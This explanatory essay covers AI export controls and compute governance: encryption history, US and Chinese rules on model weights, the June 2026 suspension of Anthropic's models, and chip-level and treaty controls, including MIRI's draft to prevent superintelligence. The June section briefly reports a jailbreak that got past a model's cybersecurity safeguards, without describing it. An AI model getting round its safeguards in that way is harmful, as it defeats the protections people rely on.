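### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. The aim was to let intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications. The government readily approved products with keys of up to 40 bits, which leave an eavesdropper 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, keys to try. Each further bit doubles that number. Netscape offered its web browser in two versions,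 one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else. Lotus exported its Notes software with 64-bit keys but let the National Security Agency recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 left to guess.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone encrypt email with keys far longer than the government would license. Somebody put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, but the investigation had no effect on the copies. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

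The export rules covered software on a disk or a network but not printed books, and PGP's supporters took advantage of this. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a newer version, corrected the scanning errors and released a working program that nobody had exported illegally.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that programmers read source code to learn how a method works, so requiring a licence to publish it amounts to censorship in advance. A district judge agreed with him in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court voted two to one in his favour in 1999.

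The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. The case therefore did not establish that code is speech, though people often remember it that way. A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did hold in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Bernstein panel had also called its holding narrow. It said that much software is surely not expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the form that machines run and people hardly ever read. A weights file is closer to object code. Kimi K3 would fill roughly 900 million printed pages, and a reader would learn nothing from any of them. A developer would have a harder time than Bernstein did arguing that the First Amendment protects weights.

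In January 2000 the US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption. Companies could now export mass-market products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and anyone could post encryption source code online as long as they told the government where it was. Foreign companies had been selling encryption products that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops needed secure payments from foreign customers, Congress was considering bills to loosen the rules, and the government had a fair chance of losing in court.

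By then the 40-bit limit made little sense. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and it could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. A key length written into law becomes outdated, much as a FLOP threshold does.

The controls delayed the arrival of strong encryption in ordinary American products for most of a decade, although foreigners who looked for it could always get it. The delay helped eavesdroppers considerably, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser. The controls also unintentionally left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many web servers into using the old export-grade keys, which the servers still supported fifteen years after the rules requiring them had ended.

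A frontier model should be easier to contain than encryption software in one respect. A competent programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published paper, so foreign companies didn't need American files. But anyone who wants to reproduce a model from a paper must still pay for an enormous training run. The moral case for restriction also differs, because weak encryption left ordinary users exposed, while delaying the spread of a dangerous model may protect them.

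American export law generally does not control published information, but the government made an exception for encryption software, which stayed under control even after anyone could download it. This exception was the most contentious part of the encryption rules and produced most of their absurd results. Changes in 2000 largely removed it. American rules on AI have so far exempted whatever is already public, as the encryption rules largely did after 2000.

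### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States issued its first export control on model weights a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), best known for its worldwide limits on chips, also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled goods, as ECCN 4E091. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights to any country. The bureau considered diversion a greater risk for weights than for chips, because thieves can copy a stolen weights file and send it anywhere at once.

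According to a law firm's briefing on the website Mondaq, the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later rounds of training. In the earlier example, that much computing took 29,000 chips 100 days. Officials would refuse a licence by default unless the destination was one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan or Germany. The rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to American export law, so the United States could use its control over chips to claim legal authority over the weights.

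There were three exemptions:

- Weights that somebody had already published needed no licence.
- A closed model built on a published one was exempt if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if it had taken less training compute than the most compute-intensive published model.

The third exemption is the cleverest part of the rule. If somebody publishes a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with less is automatically exempt, so officials don't waste effort guarding models that are worse than what anyone can download. But the exemption compares models by training compute, so it would also exempt a far more capable model trained on less compute with better methods. A large enough Chinese release could also loosen American controls on American models.

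Under the first exemption, an American developer would have needed a licence to sell its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. This is hard to defend as security policy, although it follows from the older principle about published information, and no licence could have restricted weights once they were published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also said that it was imposing no new restrictions on access to models over the internet, whether through apps or through programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model. Since the leading developers hardly ever sell the weights of their best models, the control would mostly have governed where they could keep their own copies and how well they had to guard them abroad. That is sensible to regulate, but it is much narrower than the name "worldwide licence requirement"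 suggests.

The rule had little or no effect. When the bureau published the rule, it believed that no existing model met the threshold. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the formal steps to remove it. In July 2026, National Law Review found the text of ECCN 4E091 still in the federal regulations and noted that it could be revived without a new rule or notice. The department had promised a replacement by the end of September. The dormant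 control probably has some effect on cautious lawyers, but no one has shown that it has kept any model weights in the country.

### The letter that switched off two models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The programme was voluntary, and the order stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two new models.

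Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company by letter to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released only days before. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. An AI company normally knows a customer's email address and payment card, neither of which proves citizenship. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

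The government seems to have been worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's account, the method could bypass limits on using Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A bipartisan group of House members wrote on 18 June to ask for the government's reasons and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. When Duncan (2026) reported on their letter in The Washington Post, the government had still given no official explanation.

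The order's legal form was also unusual. Harvard Law Review identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without publishing it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

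It is unclear whether the department had this power. When a person in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer, the weights never move, so the company may not have exported anything. In January 2025 the same bureau had not restricted this kind of access, and it had advised cloud companies that renting out computing capacity remotely was not an export. An answer could also count as an export, since one that contains a working exploit is technical information that has crossed a border. But the company would then have to treat a great many ordinary answers as possible exports. Anthropic complied the same evening, so the episode did not settle the question.

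Access returned in stages. A second letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press and dated to 26 June by National Law Review, ended the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, with additional safeguards. In late July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

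The government showed impressive control by using one letter to cut off most of the world's access to two frontier models in an evening, and the developer got time to strengthen a safeguard before letting people back in. Neither would have been possible if people had already downloaded the models. The order was less impressive as an act of good government, because the government never set out its evidence and the public can't tell whether the danger justified the order. People could also easily suspect that the order was meant as punishment, because the administration had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a court had blocked parts of that action in March. A government that can switch off a model on secret grounds can also use that power to punish a company, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing when the order is an unpublished letter.

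The order did nothing about other developers' models, of course. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in the middle of June, while Fable 5 was switched off.

### The dispute over open weights after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and uploaded its weights eleven days later. During those eleven days, only someone in Beijing could in principle have prevented the release of the weights, though people in Washington argued about it too.

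On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and suggested that the company had got around the chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the options under discussion also included a trade blacklist of Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

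The advocates of restriction had three complaints, which call for different remedies. One was theft through illicit distillation, which Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Fable 5 probably doesn't explain much of Kimi K3, because it was available for only a few days in June and then for about two weeks before K3 appeared. That left time for some useful examples in the last rounds of training but not for much more. Moonshot may have learned from older Claude models for longer, as Anthropic alleged in February. Still, if a company obtained a model's abilities by fraud, the model's developer has a grievance whether or not the copy is dangerous.

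Another complaint was that Moonshot had trained on smuggled chips, which BIS was investigating and which is a matter for the chip controls. The third was that published models are dangerous because criminals and hostile states can download them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Only the third complaint is about openness itself, and it would apply equally to an American company that had trained its model honestly.

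Opponents organised quickly. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, 179 start-ups sent the administration a letter against a ban, which they said would "function as a tax on intelligence". Two days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a broader open letter. The first version, preserved in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft. By 3 August, the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Google and Amazon. The expanded list also includes OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) notes, but not Anthropic.

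Much of the letter is about economics. Start-ups and universities can build on an open-weight model without paying for a training run, customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and competition brings prices down. These benefits are real, and the evidence on use supports them. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to different models.

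On security, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of model weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The Anthropic shutdown six weeks earlier was a fair example of the last point.

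Advocates of open weights also compare them with open-source software, whose flaws many people can find and fix. The comparison holds for faults that users want fixed, such as a model writing insecure code by mistake, but not for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can keep using the old version. The argument that open weights help defenders is stronger, but it depends on how quickly defenders can act. A hospital can't replace its software the day after a new exploit appears, so equal access to a model doesn't give attackers and defenders equal chances.

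Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and were preparing to list their shares, and the New York Times reported that both had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's signing the letter, though the company told the Times that open and closed models each have a role and that the Chinese releases were a reason for a national framework. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" about money and market power. Those interests probably explain which arguments each company made, but his description seems too cynical because some of the arguments are good regardless of who makes them.

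The proposed ban on American cloud companies hosting Kimi K3 would have made it harder for law-abiding American businesses to rent the model. It would not have stopped anyone from downloading the file and running it on their own machines, as a careful criminal would. Sanctions make more sense because they act on the developer. A company that expects to lose foreign customers or access to rented American chips may reconsider its next release, though sanctions might also convince it that it had nothing left to lose by going ahead.

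### What the White House decided on 4 August

On 4 August 2026, officials told leading AI companies at a closed White House meeting that the testing framework called for by the June order would exclude open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report the same exemption. The administration did not publish the decision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework, which officials had completed in August, was still not public. The closest available primary text is therefore the June order, and the exact wording of the exemption is unknown.

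The exemption applied only to voluntary testing, so it released nobody from a duty. It also gave open-weight developers no protection against sanctions or a later ban, although people on both sides have treated it as a ruling on whether open-weight models should be legal. The Decoder describes the administration as having backed off "for now" and says industry officials expect nothing drastic before President Xi Jinping's visit in September.

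As a safety measure, the exemption for open-weight models is misdirected, because a test before release is most useful for models that nobody can restrict afterwards. One practical justification is that few people would expect a Chinese company to hand an unreleased model to the National Security Agency, which helps to run the American scheme. Another is that American officials can test the weights without asking once they are public, as they did with GLM-5.2. But those tests come too late to affect the release, and the first justification doesn't apply to American developers of open-weight models, whom the government could have asked to submit their models.

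Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made a more general argument against regulation, saying that any regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. He has a point about fixed thresholds, but it is much less clear why a request to test a model before publication would become obsolete, whatever the model can do.

### China's Announcement No. 48

The Chinese government has more influence over open-weight models than the American government, because Chinese companies make nearly all of the best ones. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, pointed out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Beijing could already limit open releases. He took the lack of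 limits as a sign that officials didn't think these releases were dangerous enough to restrict. He thought that if limits did come, companies might take down the official copies of models they had already published, but only as a formality.

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export, 23 of them in AI. The additions are a draft for public comment, and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns companies not to treat the proposed bans or exemptions as law. However, a duty to register certain exports took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it.

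The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or meets a defined standard for being among the world's best. "Core technology" covers more than the American rule does. It includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster.

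Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. It may well be under the compute limit. On the rough supposition used earlier, that the model uses a fiftieth of its weights for each token, and assuming 30 trillion tokens of training text, the main training run took about

$$6 \times (5.6\times10^{10}) \times (3\times10^{13}) \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations,}$$

a tenth of the threshold. The inputs are guesses, but they show why a second criterion matters. A law that counted only operations, as ECCN 4E091 did, could miss a model of this kind altogether. The size limit has its own weakness, since a developer can stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. The test of ability is the hardest to evade and will also be the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide which benchmarks count.

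Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive class. It would restrict the export of models trained on "important data", unless such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets further conditions. It would also ban the export of AI for generating malicious code and restrict the export of AI for finding software flaws, which defenders also use. These entries come closer to targeting fixed capabilities than anything in the American rule.

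Under the interim duty, a company must already register before it sells a listed technology to a foreigner or licenses one for use abroad, which includes licensing weights. It must also register when a foreigner takes control of the technology's owner. The duty covers deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The government learns from registration what is leaving the country but does not gain a veto over each case, though registration would make a later veto much easier to exercise.

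The draft excludes technology in the public domain. It also excludes services. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model in China through an app, a website or an API doesn't receive the technology, so no export takes place. The draft also excludes lightweight versions that run on a phone or a laptop, although the ministry has not defined "lightweight".

The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases and for companies that run their own models in their own clouds abroad. Officials normally grant an automatic licence to anybody who files the right papers, so it works more like a record than a barrier. Moonshot could then still release a future Kimi on Hugging Face after telling the government about it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that all of this depends on the final text. The ministry could later use the licence to stop a release, by attaching conditions or processing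 applications slowly, and that may be part of its appeal to officials who haven't made up their minds.

### What a government can still switch off

The American and Chinese measures divide the problem in much the same way, though they come from different legal systems and presumably different motives.

| | US rule of January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
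| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Licence | Licence | Licence, or a ban for some models |
| Answering foreigners' questions from a server at home | Free | Licence | Free |
| Publishing new weights | Free | Did not arise | Automatic licence |
| Using weights that are already public | Free | Did not arise | Free |
| In force? | On the books, not enforced | Partly lifted after two weeks | Draft, with registration in force |

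Neither government has tried to control weights that are already public, and trying would achieve little. The encryption rules did cover published software, but the program kept spreading while investigators pursued its developer.

Governments still have a real choice about weights that have not yet been released. Moonshot has offices and staff in Beijing, and if the Chinese government had told it on 20 July not to upload Kimi K3, the weights would very probably have stayed on its servers. The United States could give an American developer the same order, subject to a free speech argument in court. Each country can only put pressure on the other's companies, through sanctions or the supply of chips. For example, National Law Review reports that under the American conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer model weights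 trained on them. That promise is hard to enforce because nobody can tell from a weights file which chips produced it.

Served models are the easiest to control, and the June letter shows how completely a government can cut off access to them. But each use of that power makes it less useful. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. A foreign hospital or bank that saw Fable 5 become unavailable on a Friday evening has a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even a somewhat worse one. The customers most likely to do this are ones that no government was trying to keep from using AI.

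## Restricting the computer itself

Nobody can recall a published weights file, so a government that wants to stop people from using one has to control the machines that run it. Most of these are general-purpose computers, which can run any program their owners give them. People have long tried to make such machines block certain programs and still run all others, with mostly discouraging results. Most current proposals for AI chips would instead limit how much computing people can do, which is easier.

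### Doctorow's argument

The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued in *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody wants to forbid. He said legislators would never restrict wheels to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody can make a wheel that works only for honest people. But they might well ban hands-free phones in cars, since a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thinks legislators mistake a program for a feature like the phone, so removing one from a computer sounds to them like an equally modest request.

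A computer, like the wheel, has many uses. Its processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, and every program is some combination of them. A manufacturer can't remove the instructions that a forbidden program uses without also disabling many other programs. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, which computers also do to draw game scenes and forecast the weather.

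The manufacturer can instead add software that blocks particular programs. But an owner who wants to run those programs will try to remove the software, so the manufacturer has to hide it or stop the owner from changing it. Doctorow calls the result a fully functional computer with spyware on it. His later essay *The battle for Ring Zero* distinguishes more exactly between an appliance, which can't run a program, and a machine that can run it but is set up not to, and so treats its owner as a potential attacker.

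His technical claim has held up well. Fifteen years later, there is still no general-purpose processor that can run every program except a chosen one. His prediction that bans on programs would be "wholly ineffective" is a much stronger claim, and whether it is right depends on what a ban is for.

### What Rice's theorem proves

People sometimes support Doctorow's side with Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever prints a certain text. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

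To prove this, suppose we had a perfect checker for programs that print the forbidden text. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its output discarded and then prints the text. The new program prints the text only if P eventually finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

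Rice's theorem rules out a perfect inspector of programs, but most restrictions don't need one. A checker can reject every program it can't verify, though this blocks some harmless ones. The theorem covers only behaviour, so a computer can still check whether a program carries the manufacturer's signature. The proof also depends on programs that may run forever. A computer can determine whether a program prints the text within its first billion steps by running it for that many steps. A chip can count its operations and stop at a limit even if nobody understands the program.

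The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model's answers, because the number of possible prompts is finite. A model that accepts at most 8,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. In principle a tester could try them all, but in practice nobody could try more than a tiny fraction, so the obstacle is the number of prompts rather than undecidability.

AI poses a more basic problem than the theorem does. The same program can run a dangerous model or a harmless one, because the difference is in the weights. With some models, whether the use is harmful depends only on what the user wants, which no inspection of a program can reveal. A defender and a criminal, for example, may both ask for flaws in the same software.

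### Consoles and phones

Game consoles and iPhones show that limiting devices to approved programs can work for years on hundreds of millions of machines. The manufacturer signs each program it approves with a secret key. Every device contains a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them. The device won't start a program without a valid signature. Nobody needs to predict what an unapproved program would do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

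Restricting a computer makes it less general, because the owner can run only what the manufacturer allows. A government can also pressure the manufacturer. Doctorow recounts that when the Chinese government banned tools that hide internet use from its surveillance, Apple blocked them in its Chinese app store. Calling every restricted device spyware seems too strong, because people who buy a console generally know that it only plays approved games. But Apple's Chinese customers lost a protection they could have installed on an ordinary computer.

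Requiring programs to be signed wouldn't by itself stop anyone from running a forbidden model, because the weights are data. An approved program that opens weights files will open any file in the right format. A manufacturer could have the program check for a list of banned files, but changing a single weight would defeat the check, for the reason given earlier. A list of permitted files would be much more effective, but everybody who adjusted a model would then need approval, including hospitals, universities and hobbyists. The rule would also have to cover ordinary personal computers, most of which let their owners replace even the operating system. Machines already in people's homes would stay unlocked until they wore out.

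### Copy protection on discs

Software companies began locking discs when programs came on floppies. According to Doctorow, they added deliberate defects that a copy would lack, or required a plug-in device or a page from a thick manual. He says these measures failed for two reasons. They annoyed paying customers, who lost the use of their backups, but didn't affect people who had unlocked copies. And once one skilled person had unlocked a program, everybody else could copy the result.

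The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 led many countries to prohibit breaking such locks or telling others how. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and in 1999 a program that could decrypt them appeared on the internet. An American court ordered a magazine to stop publishing the program. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, accepting that computer code is speech but allowing the restriction because of what the program did. A Norwegian court acquitted one of the program's developers in 2003, and the program remained easy to find throughout both cases.

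The record company Sony BMG went further in 2005. By Doctorow's count, it put software on about six million audio CDs. The software installed itself on customers' computers, interfered with copying and hid its own presence. Within weeks of its discovery, criminals were using it to hide malicious software. Sony BMG recalled the discs and later agreed with American regulators to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers. This is the best single piece of evidence for Doctorow's prediction that attempts to control personal computers end in software that works against the owner.

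Doctorow opposes copy protection, and the film studios would give a different account. They still encrypt discs and streams, presumably because this stops much casual copying by people who would never look for an unlocked version. Doctorow quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten's answer to that defence, "Keeping honest users honest is like keeping tall users tall." The joke is a little unfair to the studios, which profit from every casual copy they prevent. It applies better to dangerous AI models, because the few determined people who would get past a lock are the ones a government most wants to stop.

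### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, gamers could hardly buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people to run a certain calculation repeatedly on their computers. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect this calculation and run it at about half speed, while games ran normally. In May, it extended the limit to new versions of several other cards. It also sold separate cards for miners.

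In March 2021, Nvidia released a test version of its driver software that accidentally removed the mining limit from the RTX 3060. By August, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed on limited cards, and by May 2022 they could reach full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia's next generation of gaming cards had no limiter.

The case counts partly against Doctorow. The limiter distinguished one use of a general-purpose device from the others without reporting on anybody, and most gamers never noticed it. For about fifteen months it reduced what at least some miners could earn from a card, which has some value if the aim is to gain time.

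Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, however, is a discouraging precedent for limiting AI on gaming cards. Nvidia had to recognise a single calculation that never changed, whereas AI models come in many designs and their developers keep changing them. Games also use small AI models to sharpen their pictures, so a limiter would have to distinguish permitted models from forbidden ones. The miners who defeated Nvidia's limit were working for fairly modest profits, while a foreign government would have far more money and patience.

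### Chips that enforce rules

Rules built into data-centre chips can avoid most of this trouble, because they can limit how much computing is done instead of what it is for. One design is an expiring licence, in which the authority issues a signed permission for a number of operations or a period of time. The chip counts down and stops or slows when the permission runs out. Another design limits how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside a small group. The chips could then still run finished models but would be poor at training a very large one, though better methods for training across slow connections would weaken this limit.

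No current American law requires such a mechanism. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, concerns location verification, which would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That bill would require a licence for each advanced processor, which would have to verify the licence before connecting.

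The technology isn't ready to withstand a determined opponent. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in a 2024 CNAS report that mechanisms able to resist a capable state acting in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues used the same range more than a year later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), because they knew of no significant progress. Once the mechanisms were developed, existing chips would still have to be replaced or retrofitted.

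A remote off switch is also dangerous because anyone who obtained the authority's secret key could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. Doctorow points out that manufacturers often make the protected part of a chip unchangeable so that attackers can't alter it, which also prevents anyone from repairing a flaw in it. Foreign buyers might reasonably hesitate to buy chips that Washington can turn off, especially after the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

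Toner doubts that rules in a chip's built-in software would stop terrorists, but she thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. That seems right. Two governments that have agreed to inspections can enter the building, count the chips and look for tampering, so they don't have to rely only on what the chip reports. Someone with a few chips in a basement faces no inspections and can take as long as they need to try to disable the rules.

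### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty based on controlling hardware. The United States and China would lead it, and its purpose would be to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They believe present methods would probably lead to superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

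| What someone does | Threshold | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model | Over 10²² operations | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Trains a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further trains a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeps AI chips in one place or one network | Over 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

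These thresholds are very low by current standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. MIRI explains that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, and compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff. The low thresholds also allow for some improvement in algorithms before the treaty is in place.

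The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training, since it would make a prohibited training run very slow. On optimistic but realistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of larger clusters could keep their chips, under monitoring, and those whose chips had to move to another building could still use them remotely.

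The limit would spare nearly all private people, but it could cover more of them than the price suggests, because the draft counts memory as well as speed and sets the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which its processor can use to run AI models. Three with the full 512 gigabytes in one office cost roughly $30,000 and would exceed the limit if officials counted that memory. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet.

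The limit also fails to prevent some serious training. The eight basement chips described in earlier sections would be legal and unmonitored. At the speed assumed there, they would pass 10²² operations in about five weeks and 10²³ in about a year, and the owner would be breaking the treaty by then. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find clusters of 10,000, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

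Even this treaty would not stop people from running models that are already public, because Scher and colleagues consider that infeasible. They propose only to prevent large modifications to those models. They write that if someone had already trained a model whose use alone could cause a catastrophe, governments would need more invasive measures to control inference as well as training. They want to stop before that point and offer no plan for what to do if it is passed.

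The draft would still make the largest models harder to run. Kimi K3 at 4 bits needs more fast memory than the limit allows, so running it at full speed would require a monitored facility. But the version compressed to 2.5 bits fits on a single server, which is under the limit.

### From sixteen chips to a gaming computer

Toner's imagined uranium inspectors eventually had to watch anybody with a large enough plot of ordinary soil. MIRI's limit on chips allows us to say who would own the soil. If better algorithms reduce the computing required for a dangerous capability threefold each year, the limit has to shrink threefold each year to give the same protection. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it reaches an owner with $n$ of them after

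$$t = \frac{\ln(16/n)}{\ln 3}$$

years, and sooner if algorithms improve faster. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, which gives the last two rows of this table.

| Who comes under the limit | H100-equivalents | Years, if the need falls 3 times a year | Years, if it falls 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-funded university laboratory | 16 | 0 | 0 |
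| The owner of one eight-chip server | 8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The owner of a single H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| The owner of a strong home computer | 1/3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| The owner of a weaker home computer | 1/10 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

These times assume that research continues at its usual pace under the treaty and that the original limit had no safety margin, so they are not forecasts. They also leave out improvements in home computers, which would shorten the times. Even in the slow case, the inspectors would go from checking laboratories to checking gamers' computers in less than four years. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, while people own hundreds of millions of home computers.

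Scher and colleagues know this and reject the last step. They write that it is unclear whether anybody could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead restrict research so that the limit does not have to shrink. The draft would prohibit or control work on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

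This follows logically, since a superintelligence is a fixed capability and any restriction on a fixed capability weakens as methods improve. But it makes the treaty depend on restricting ideas, which are much harder to restrict than chips. A single new idea can also weaken the limit considerably. The transformer alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, as much as two ordinary years of progress. If somebody published another such improvement, inspectors couldn't undo its release. Governments restricted nuclear research for decades, but nuclear researchers needed material and laboratories that ordinary people didn't have, whereas an AI researcher can test many ideas on a small scale with one gaming card.

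### Whether controls would stop at the data centre

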